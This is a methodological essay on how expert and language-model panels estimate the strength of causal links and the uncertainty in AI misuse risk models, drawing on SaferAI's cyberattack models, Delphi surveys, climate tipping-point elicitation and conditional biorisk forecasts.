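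The experiment's problems also supplied every probability, so participants never had to estimate a link's strength or say how sure they were of it, which is the part that matters most for an AI risk model. BARD can collect vague probabilities, but Korb and colleagues left testing that feature to future research. A team that handled the dependence well would still get a wrong answer if it entered the wrong strengths.

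### Coherence, agreement and accuracy in AI risk models

An expert's answers are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and accurate if they match the world. Experts agree if they give similar answers. Experts A and B both estimate that attackers have a 30% success rate without AI assistance and 50% with it, which is coherent with an overall rate of 40% when half of all attackers use AI. If a large trial then found a 70% success rate with assistance, both experts would have been inaccurate even though they were coherent and agreed with each other.

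Most checks on AI risk models don't test whether the models are accurate. Accuracy is usually tested by retrospective validation, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, as insurers compare models of flood risk with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that this fails for AI risk models because the catastrophes they describe haven't occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Even for cyberattacks, sources differ widely on how much damage was done. Waiting for the data would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent those events.

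Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts didn't settle on a replacement for checking estimates against outcomes, but suggested some partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an input and sees how much the result moves. If the chance of a successful attack hardly changes when the analyst varies the estimate for one link across its whole plausible range, an error in that estimate matters less.

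Another check uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing one step from 30% to 50% and the next from 40% to 60%, so that the chance of completing both rises from 12% to 30%. If the first step is changed before the second, it adds 8 percentage points and the second adds 10. In the opposite order, the second step adds 6 points and the first adds 12. Averaging over the two orders credits the first step with 10 of the 18 points and the second with 8. If another expert puts the second step at 70% with AI, the shares become 11 and 12 points, and the ranking reverses. An analyst who found such reversals couldn't yet use the model to tell which step is more important. A stable ranking is reassuring, but every expert could have made the same mistake, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee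 the model represents the real risk.

Their paper also recommends keeping several models with different assumptions, and argues that agreement between them may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. This is reasonable for ranking safeguards, where two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same option first. It is less convincing for a decision that depends on whether risk exceeds a fixed limit, particularly if the numbers in all the models came from the same experts.

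Partial validation tests the accuracy of one component of a model at a time. Analysts can record what the model predicts for a trial of AI assistance, compare the prediction with the result, and only then add the result to the model. If they add the result first, the model will appear to have predicted it.

Jackson and colleagues also propose a register that lists each parameter's assumptions, supporting evidence and confidence level. When a new AI model or an unfamiliar kind of attack appears, the register's keepers could see which assumptions to recheck. This is a practical reason to collect confidence separately from strength, and it doesn't require combining the two. For the attack step, the keepers might record a gain of 20 points, based on one trial with students, and note that the figure assumes defenders haven't changed their software. They couldn't learn from a confidence level alone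 that a software update had made the estimate obsolete.

### Forecasts about AI that have resolved

Some expert predictions about AI can be checked against outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

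One surprise doesn't prove that 9% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability should happen about one time in eleven. The forecast was also about what AI can do, so its outcome doesn't test how well experts judge the effects of a capability. An expert could badly underestimate how soon a model will be able to write working attack code and still be right about how much such a model would help an attacker.

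### Tests of language-model panels

*Scalable Delphi* tests whether panels of language models could stand in for human experts. A panel must predict quantities that are similar to the ones in question but can be checked, and its estimates must improve when it gets relevant evidence. Failing either test would disqualify it. Agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons count only as supporting evidence, because human panels can be wrong too.

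The estimates that could be checked were of success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hid one AI system's score, gave a panel of five simulated experts the other systems' scores, and asked for the missing one. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other systems' scores. The panel's estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores.

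The correlation for BountyBench, one of the benchmarks, makes the panels look better than they were, because some types of task are much easier than others. Guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

The panels also passed the evidence test. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were −0.22 and −0.40 when the researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the AI systems, and rose to 0.97 and 0.92 when they revealed them. A panel can get a negative correlation by guessing the average of the remaining scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average, so a panel that always guessed it would have a correlation of −1.

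The panels' ranges did worse than their best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The simulated experts gave "plausibility ranges" without stating how likely each range was to contain the true score, so nobody can measure how overconfident they were. The fourth step of the four-step question asks for that likelihood and would have made the measurement possible.

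These tests provide little evidence about causal links in the real world. A panel that can predict an AI system's benchmark score from the scores of similar systems may still misjudge how much the system helps a criminal. The largest deviation on one benchmark came when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see, as new AI models often do. The accuracy test also used a single round of answers, so it doesn't show whether feedback between rounds improves them.

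*Scalable Delphi* also compared panels of language models with human panels in three earlier studies, two on cyber risk and one on ice sheets, and found agreement on most quantities. The written reasons were useful where the panels disagreed. In a study of ransomware, the reasons showed that a question was unclear about which earlier events to assume, and repeating it with clearer wording produced consistent estimates. An organiser who had collected only numbers could have mistaken the effect of the unclear wording for a real disagreement about the strength of a link.

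### Whether uncertain links are the ones that matter

Asking experts how confident they are in each link would be especially useful if they were least confident in the links that most affect the result. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a factual question that a model answers differently in separate attempts at the same forecast, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

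The researchers collected forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each one, a model named in advance the likely cruxes, meaning the questions on which forecasts would differ. The researchers then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find the questions on which they did differ, and grouped questions that meant the same thing. The two lists overlapped less than if the questions had been pooled and split at random. The model did better when it could read a single finished forecast, but it still missed many cruxes.

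If two methods produce different kinds of question, their lists will overlap less than two random halves of the pooled list, so this result doesn't mean that the models were worse than guessing. For one game, the model suggested in advance that free throws might be decisive, while a crux from the finished forecasts was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The instructions also differed. In one case the model had to look for facts that reasonable analysts might dispute, and in the other it had to look for specific premises behind two written arguments.

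The study doesn't show whether links flagged as uncertain are the ones that matter, because nobody rated confidence in a causal link. Human experts may also know their own doubts better than these models did. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of importance, too. If every forecast relies on the same false belief, comparing the forecasts won't reveal that the belief matters, even though correcting it would change them all.

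CruxBench, another 2026 test that Reber and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring importance. It scores a crux by how far a prediction market moves once its answer is known. The best language model scored 0.016 bits, and a method that picked the moment at random scored 0.007. In a similar test for AI risk, experts would name their least certain links. Researchers would then run trials on some of those links and some of the others, and compare how far each result moved the estimate for the whole pathway.

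## What AI risk studies have asked experts

A study of AI risk may ask experts to judge a single step of an attack or the total harm from a whole class of risks. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has examined single links in unusual detail. It published a pilot study in March 2025, then a full method and nine models of cyberattacks in December 2025.

### One link and one number

The pilot covered one step of a criminal group's attack on a large company: developing and deploying malicious software. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that, if the earlier steps have worked, the group succeeds at this step 25% of the time without a language model. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. For each task, the experts estimated the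 group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its language model could solve. The experts entered a percentage and a short reason, but no range.

The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes for each task, including five for discussion. Twenty people received invitations and nine took part, but two left early and the researchers dropped two others who had misread the question. That left five complete sets of answers, three from group A and two from group B. These are the averages of the final answers, with the two who left early included for the first two tasks:

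| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The five answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, none of them near the combined average of 58%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought isolated puzzles reveal little about real attacks, which involve many connected problems.

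Group B's reason for its low numbers was doubt about the evidence. Its members may have been fairly sure that such a model would add only 13 percentage points, or they may have thought it could add 40 but lowered their answers because the puzzles hadn't convinced them. In the second case, a study showing that puzzle scores predict success in real attacks should raise their estimates sharply. An analyst who has only the percentages can't tell which case applies.

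Some experts wrote their doubts in the box for reasons. One questioned the evidence, wondering whether the human solving time was a misleading guide to difficulty. Another doubted their own judgement, thinking an estimate might be too high because they were weak in Java, the programming language the task involved. Neither comment affected the calculation. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve that gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed. As in Bates's survey, the uncertainty in the result came from disagreement between experts, who had no way to include their own.

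Discussion also changed the answers. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. On the four-hour task, a member of group A moved from 40% to 55%, close to the 60% the other two gave. The gap between the two groups' averages for that task grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, because each group heard only its own arguments.

The experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Different answers would justify different estimates, so some of the disagreement may not have been about AI. Participants also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task.

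### Four answers for each parameter

The December method removes some of this ambiguity. Murray and colleagues count a task as solvable if the model succeeds more than nine times in ten, and they assume that it usually fails at anything harder. They then ask what value a parameter would have if attackers had full access to such a model. The parameter may be the chance of completing a step or any other input to the cyberattack model, such as the number of attackers. Experts answer the four-step question for each parameter, so the method collects precision and stated coverage as well as a central estimate.

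However, the experts estimate the parameter's value with AI, not the change that AI causes. The researchers set the baseline without AI using past incidents and published statistics, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. The strength of the link is therefore the difference between two estimates from different people, each with its own range. As in the earlier example of attack success rates, the two ranges don't determine how uncertain the difference is.

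*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals steal and encrypt its files and demand payment. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

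That one model has ten parameters and five levels of AI ability for each, so each expert would give 50 sets of four answers, or 200 numbers in a round and 400 over two rounds. Hemming and colleagues advise asking for at most 60 to 80 numbers a day, so a single round would take about three days. SaferAI let the experts work in their own time and saved some effort by skipping steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

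A computer then combines the answers by fitting a curve to each expert's four numbers, using a Beta distribution for probabilities and a related curve called PERT for quantities such as the number of attackers. In each run of the simulation, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly damage. Using one expert for the whole run keeps that expert's answers together, which Bates's mixing did not. But the draws don't carry an expert's misjudgement of one link over to the next, so the simulation can still leave out an error that affects all of that expert's answers.

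The ranges affect the expected risk here even when the links are independent, because SaferAI treats a best guess as the most likely value and not as the mean. The PERT curve has this mean:

mean = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) ÷ 6

Suppose two experts both think 20 is the most likely number of attacking groups. The first sets limits of 10 and 30, which give a mean of 20, and the second sets limits of 10 and 120, which give a mean of 35. An analyst who used only the best guess of 20 would understate the second expert's expected number of groups by over 40%.

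### Why the ranges cover only lack of knowledge

Murray and colleagues intend the ranges to leave out chance. They therefore instruct language models that stand in for experts to estimate the average probability of completing a step, over attempts by attackers of varying skill against targets with varying defences.

The simulation follows the same rule. Each run fixes one value for every parameter and calculates the damage with no further randomness. The spread of the results therefore shows how uncertain the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year.

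The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $0.5 million each and the other costs $50.5 million. The average is $1 million. An expert who knows this can rightly give a very narrow range around $1 million, but a decision-maker who saw only that range would have no warning of the $50.5 million loss. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates the total risk in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also mention a possible extension with two levels of simulation, one for lack of knowledge and one for chance.

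The method's stated aim is to support claims such as "there is an X% probability that annual damage exceeds $Y." The simulation supports a slightly different claim, about the probability that *expected* annual damage exceeds $Y. A company deciding how much insurance to buy would need the probability for actual damage.

The ranges also apply only within the model. If attackers could reach their goal by a route missing from the diagram, experts' answers about the listed steps would not reveal it. Murray and colleagues omitted a leak term, which would account for such routes, to keep the models simple.

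It is also unclear whether experts can follow the instruction. One of SaferAI's baseline estimates for a ransomware step has a best guess of 50% and a range from 20% to 90%. Such a wide range could reflect doubt about the average or, equally, the difference between well-defended and badly defended businesses. Asking experts what would have to be true for each end of the range to be correct would help analysts find out which it is.

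### What the human panel found difficult

The nine experts differed in how they used the ranges. For each expert, SaferAI calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The idea is that someone who disagrees with well-informed colleagues should be less sure and give a wider range. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

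*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that some experts adjust their ranges appropriately, while others may be consistently overconfident or underconfident. It also notes that its measure doesn't test calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert with a narrow range far from the average may know more than the others. The measure also compares the widths of the ranges without first rescaling them to the same coverage.

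Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit.

Two answers stood out. One expert estimated a parameter at a third of the baseline without AI, and may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability. That could be a sign of fatigue, but an expert who thinks the benchmark has no bearing on that parameter should also answer this way. Asking whether the link exists would have distinguished between these explanations.

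SaferAI's questions were demanding. Attackers may need to repeat a step several times, for example each time they move to another computer on a network, and succeeding may become easier after the first time. SaferAI asked for one probability that covered every repetition, which shortened the questionnaire but left each expert to combine the repetitions in their head.

### Language models in place of experts

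For the other eight models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human panel.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the model multiplies its parameters. If the simulated experts' figures for the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack were each half the human figures, their total would be an eighth of the human total, even with identical probabilities. In the ransomware model, the human estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

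The two panels also differed in their uncertainty. The human results had longer tails at higher levels of AI ability, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen AI systems that capable, but the simulated results didn't. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model played all five. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, although the instructions implied that this couldn't happen.

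Strangely, estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, when attackers got the best AI available in October 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, as they explained in their written reasons. But their ranges also contributed, and SaferAI found that these were often much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, even though the simulated experts had seen the baseline ranges.

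The PERT formula shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 20 attackers and limits of 10 and 120, so its mean is 35. A simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number to 25, but gives limits of 15 and 35:

(15 + 4 × 25 + 35) ÷ 6 = 25

The best guess rises by five attackers, but the mean falls by ten. The model's output would therefore show AI reducing the number of attackers, although the expert believes AI increases it. So asking for precision separately can make an estimate of a link worse if the ranges with and without AI come from different sources. Asking about the change itself, with its own range, would avoid this.

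SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones, but one person's check can't replace an expert panel. The finding that then-current AI increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore based mostly on estimates from one language model.

### Warnings about weak sources

SaferAI's baseline estimates come with something close to an evidence rating. Its researchers wrote a reason for each estimate, and the reasons that Murray and colleagues reproduce for three ransomware steps all end with a warning that the source material is weak. The simulation doesn't use these warnings, and because they are the same for all three steps, they don't help readers decide which step to investigate first.

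The reasons come from a test of the review process. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a reviewer. They had told him that it might contain false values, but not which ones:

| Step | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
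| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates in the right direction, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works at least for cyberattacks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test had only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, and he called an increase of 35 percentage points only "a little high". Murray and colleagues also don't report how he responded to the nine unaltered estimates. If he thought most of those were slightly high too, his comments on the false ones would be weaker evidence. The false figures also had weak-source warnings, so the warnings couldn't have helped him find them.

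### One question about total damage

One objection to SaferAI's design is that analysts may learn more from a direct question about total damage than from dozens of small questions. An expert who has followed ransomware for years may have a good sense of how much it costs the economy but little idea how often attackers succeed at each step.

Murray and colleagues accept much of this when they discuss how finely to divide a model. Experts can draw on general knowledge when they estimate a broad outcome, while a list of steps inevitably leaves out some of the ways an attack could succeed. Experts who judge narrow steps may also imagine different attacks, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would add more error than it removes.

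They favour smaller questions, arguing that a broad one makes experts weigh too many things at once. Smaller questions also reveal which step holds attackers back, and analysts can match each step to a benchmark that tests the relevant skill. Publishing the separate numbers lets other experts point to the one they dispute.

These are good reasons to divide the problem if the aim is to choose a safeguard, because an estimate of total damage doesn't show which step to block. They are weaker if a regulator only wants to know whether expected damage exceeds a limit, because a direct answer could be just as accurate and would take much less of the experts' time. The two approaches gave fairly similar answers in Bates's survey, but that doesn't show which was more accurate.

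Panels could answer both kinds of question with little extra effort. If an expert's direct estimate of damage were ten times the figure simulated from their other answers, the organiser could ask why. The expert might have thought of a route to damage that the model leaves out, or misjudged one of the steps.

### Severity without links

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts about outcomes but not about any causal links between them. The Delphi study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

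For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they add practical, cost-effective ones.

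In the first scenario, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With practical measures, both averages fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

This design captures the extreme outcomes that SaferAI's ranges miss, but it mixes chance with lack of knowledge. One expert may give catastrophe 20% because they think it would happen in one in five cases even if we understood AI perfectly. Another may think catastrophe is either certain or impossible, with impossible four times as likely. Both would put 20 points on the top level. Further research could move the second expert's answer to 0% or 100%, but it would not change the first expert's.

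The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the average might have differed with another sample of experts, and doesn't measure how sure any individual expert was.

Comparing the two scenarios gives a rough estimate of the strength of one causal link, the effect of practical measures on the chance of catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the difference is about 10 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that the larger falls for larger risks may only reflect those risks' higher starting points. They didn't ask the experts how confident they were in the difference.

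Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues had no separate place to record doubt, which affected their ratings of one risk, harm to AI systems themselves. The scale of harms covered only people and institutions, so experts were told to adapt it. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to do this, not a judgement of the risk's importance. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take low scores as a sign that the risk is minor. They could identify the problem because they had asked for written reasons; the scores alone would have looked like ordinary low estimates.

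The study used experts' assessments of their own knowledge only to decide which questions each person answered. People rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant expertise, which left between 34 and 163 experts per risk. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they work on, so the filter could also raise the estimates.

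### Costs, claims and maps of arguments

Other studies measure AI's contribution on different scales. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others (2025), who used experts to identify the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and then measured how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. An analyst can use the results to see where AI saves attackers the most effort, but still has to judge how cheaper attacks affect the number of victims.

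Righetti (2025) imagined possible results of a trial, such as AI raising by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can complete a dangerous laboratory task. He then estimated how much more likely a deliberately caused epidemic would become. This is a direct question about a link's strength, and its cause is much more concrete than a benchmark score.

A 2025 paper by Steve Barrett and others on confidence in safety cases deals with the probability that a claim is true. A language model played 50 kinds of expert to judge such claims. That probability is closer to existence confidence than anything in SaferAI's questionnaires, but safety-case claims are often about whether a system can do something. An expert who is 90% sure that a model can't complete an attack step has said little about how much the model would help a person complete it.

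Some models focus on the structure of the problem. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by AI far more capable than humans. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published its main report in 2022, mapped the hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, using software that can take probability estimates. Many arrows in the map connect claims in an argument, so the strength of an arrow is how much accepting one claim should change someone's belief in another. A January 2026 proposal for setting limits on AI-related cyber risk uses Bayesian networks, which need conditional probabilities for each link.

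### Which kinds of confidence the studies collected

The table compares the studies that collected answers from a panel, whether human or simulated:

| Study | What the panel judged | Panel | Answers for each item | Confidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, March 2025 pilot | Success at one attack step, for five levels of AI ability | Five experts with complete answers | One percentage | None |
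| SaferAI's ransomware model, December 2025 | Attackers, attempts, success at each step, and damage | Nine experts | Lowest, highest, best guess, stated coverage | Precision |
| SaferAI's nine models, December 2025 | The same kinds of parameter | Five simulated experts | Best guess and a range | Precision |
| Saeri and colleagues | Severity of harm from 24 risks | 272 experts | 100 points over five levels, in two scenarios | Uncertainty about outcomes, not links |
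| Safety-case paper, 2025 | Claims in a safety argument | 50 simulated expert profiles | A probability | Probability that a claim is true |

None of these studies asked experts how likely each causal link was to exist, or to rate the evidence for each link on a scale. None compared separate questions about strength and confidence with a single combined question.

SaferAI's two human panels can't show whether asking experts for more numbers makes their best guesses more accurate. Experts in the pilot gave one number and those in the ransomware panel gave four, but the ransomware panel also had different questions, weeks to answer instead of minutes, and a clearer definition of what the AI could do. Even if its best guesses turned out to be more accurate, any of these differences could be the reason.

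## How experts judge links that have never been observed

Many links in AI risk pathways have never been observed. For example, nobody has recorded an epidemic that someone caused with the help of an AI model, so an expert estimating how much AI raises that risk has no cases to count. The expert can still reason from theory, similar events, an experiment on part of the link, or the fact that nothing has happened yet. Some of these methods mainly help the expert estimate a link's strength, while others help them judge whether the link exists or how precisely anyone can know its strength.

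### Ranges for climate tipping points

Climate scientists had to judge unobserved links well before AI researchers did. A tipping point is a threshold at which a little more warming makes a large change in the climate system inevitable. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports experts' judgements about five such changes: collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions. Fifty-two scientists filled in a computer questionnaire in 2005 and 2006, and 43 gave probabilities.

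The scientists gave a lower and an upper probability for each event they chose to assess, under low, medium and high warming. They first chose whether the event was more likely to happen or not, then ruled out verbal labels that didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave cautious bounds. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the scientists could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

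Kriegler and colleagues interpret these bounds as betting prices. An expert whose range is 20% to 60% would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell it for 60 cents or more. Between those prices, the expert would rather not trade. This interpretation gives a range for the probability of a one-off event a definite meaning, which the IDEA protocol's ranges for single events lack. Such a range also differs from a distribution over possible probabilities, because an expert with a distribution could calculate its mean and would buy or sell at that price.

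The questionnaire also asked about links between tipping points. For each pair, the scientists said whether learning that one had been triggered would raise the chance of the other, lower it, change it in an uncertain direction or have no effect. Those who had given probabilities then gave a lower and an upper bound on the factor by which the chance would change. This is close to asking separately about existence, strength and precision, and it worked for links that nobody had ever observed. A majority saw some effect in 12 of the 20 possible links, and in seven of those the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely.

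Experts did not give a probability that each link existed, so one who was 55% sure of an effect and one who was 99% sure could both tick "raise". The published range for each link also combines the ranges of the experts who agreed with the majority about its direction, so it mixes each expert's imprecision with disagreement between experts. The published range always includes a factor of 1, which means no effect.

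The factor compares the chance of the second event after the first with its overall chance, not with its chance when the first event hasn't happened. Using the overall rate as the baseline makes the link look too weak, as in the earlier example of smokers and throat cancer. Kriegler and colleagues also asked for one factor to cover every level of warming, to keep the question simple. But if an event already has a 50% chance under high warming, the factor can't be above 2.

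The ranges for single events were wide, with a third of them covering at least half the scale from 0 to 1. But even with very cautious assumptions about how to weight the experts, the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the level in 2000, and at least 56% for more than 4°C. The upper bound was 100% in both cases. If a government would act on any risk above 10%, narrowing the ranges wouldn't change its decision, because both lower bounds are already above that threshold.

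Asking about a frightening event may push people to give it a probability above zero. Kriegler and colleagues argue that asking for ranges reduces this problem, since a doubtful expert can give a lower bound of zero. Experts did so in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. Scientists who worry about tipping points may also have been more willing to take part.

Later modelling also treats the direction of a link as uncertain. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, a 2024 study, ran a model of four linked tipping points with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales, link strengths and link directions for each future temperature path. It reports the percentage of runs that cross at least one tipping point. That percentage is a probability only if the values were sampled roughly in proportion to how likely scientists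 think they are.

If experts can't agree whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, an AI risk model should still include the link, even if its average effect is zero. If the capability is equally likely to raise attackers' success rate by 20 percentage points or lower it by 20, a baseline of 30% becomes either 50% or 10%, and only a model that includes both possibilities can show the chance of exceeding a 40% limit.

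### Conditional forecasts about AI

A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if some condition holds. The difference between forecasts under two conditions gives the strength of the link, even for an outcome that has never happened. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong records, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The panel then estimated that chance again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

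These are the median answers from the experts, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a test of solving virology problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
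| As above, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The second row is five times the first, but this ratio understates the strength of the link because the 0.3% already includes the possibility that AI would pass the virology test. If an expert thought AI had a 10% chance of passing, the risk without it would have to be about 0.17% for the average to come to 0.3%, so the ratio would be 9.

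The condition also implies other changes. An AI system that could match the best virologists by early 2026 would probably be better at many other tasks too, and its successors in 2028 would be better still. An expert may therefore be estimating the effect of fast AI progress in general. Asking the expert to imagine that only this skill improves would isolate the link, although that might be hard to imagine.

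A conditional forecast doesn't show how confident the expert is that the link exists. An answer of 1.5% could come from an expert who is sure of that figure, or from one who sees only a 10% chance that passing the test affects the risk, but thinks the risk would be 12.3% if it does. The institute's confidence intervals around the medians don't show this either because, like those of Saeri and colleagues, they measure only how much the medians might vary with a different choice of experts.

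Most of the panel had thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already met this condition by April 2025. If the forecasts were consistent, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed a different panel later that year about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was again 0.3%.

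The second panel had a different mix of experts and forecasters, and some of them may not have known about o3's result. Passing a test may also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than as a fact. Either way, analysts shouldn't enter a conditional forecast into a model as a settled link strength. They should ask the same people again once the condition is met.

The institute put broader conditions to a panel in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years:

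| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 by 2030 and by 5 by the later dates, but the difference in risk between the scenarios grows from under 1 percentage point to 8. In their written reasons, forecasters on both sides thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before so many people could die. An analyst could represent that disagreement as a separate link from warning events to regulation.

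Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so nobody can check both forecasts. The same panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. If progress is rapid and losses reach $70 billion, that forecast will have been accurate, but the 52% difference between the scenarios will remain untested.

### Measuring one part of a link

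An experiment can sometimes measure one step in a pathway to a harm that has never occurred. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

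Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial could therefore have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they decided to do after seeing the data. The model suggests that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. The analysis therefore informs link strength, precision and confidence about the effect's direction, which is close to existence confidence.

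For the three core tasks together, the model's range is 0.69 to 2.35 times the success rate without language models. That rate was 6.6%, so the top of the range would mean a success rate of about 16%. An expert who had expected most novices to succeed with AI's help would have to lower that estimate considerably, at least for these language models and conditions.

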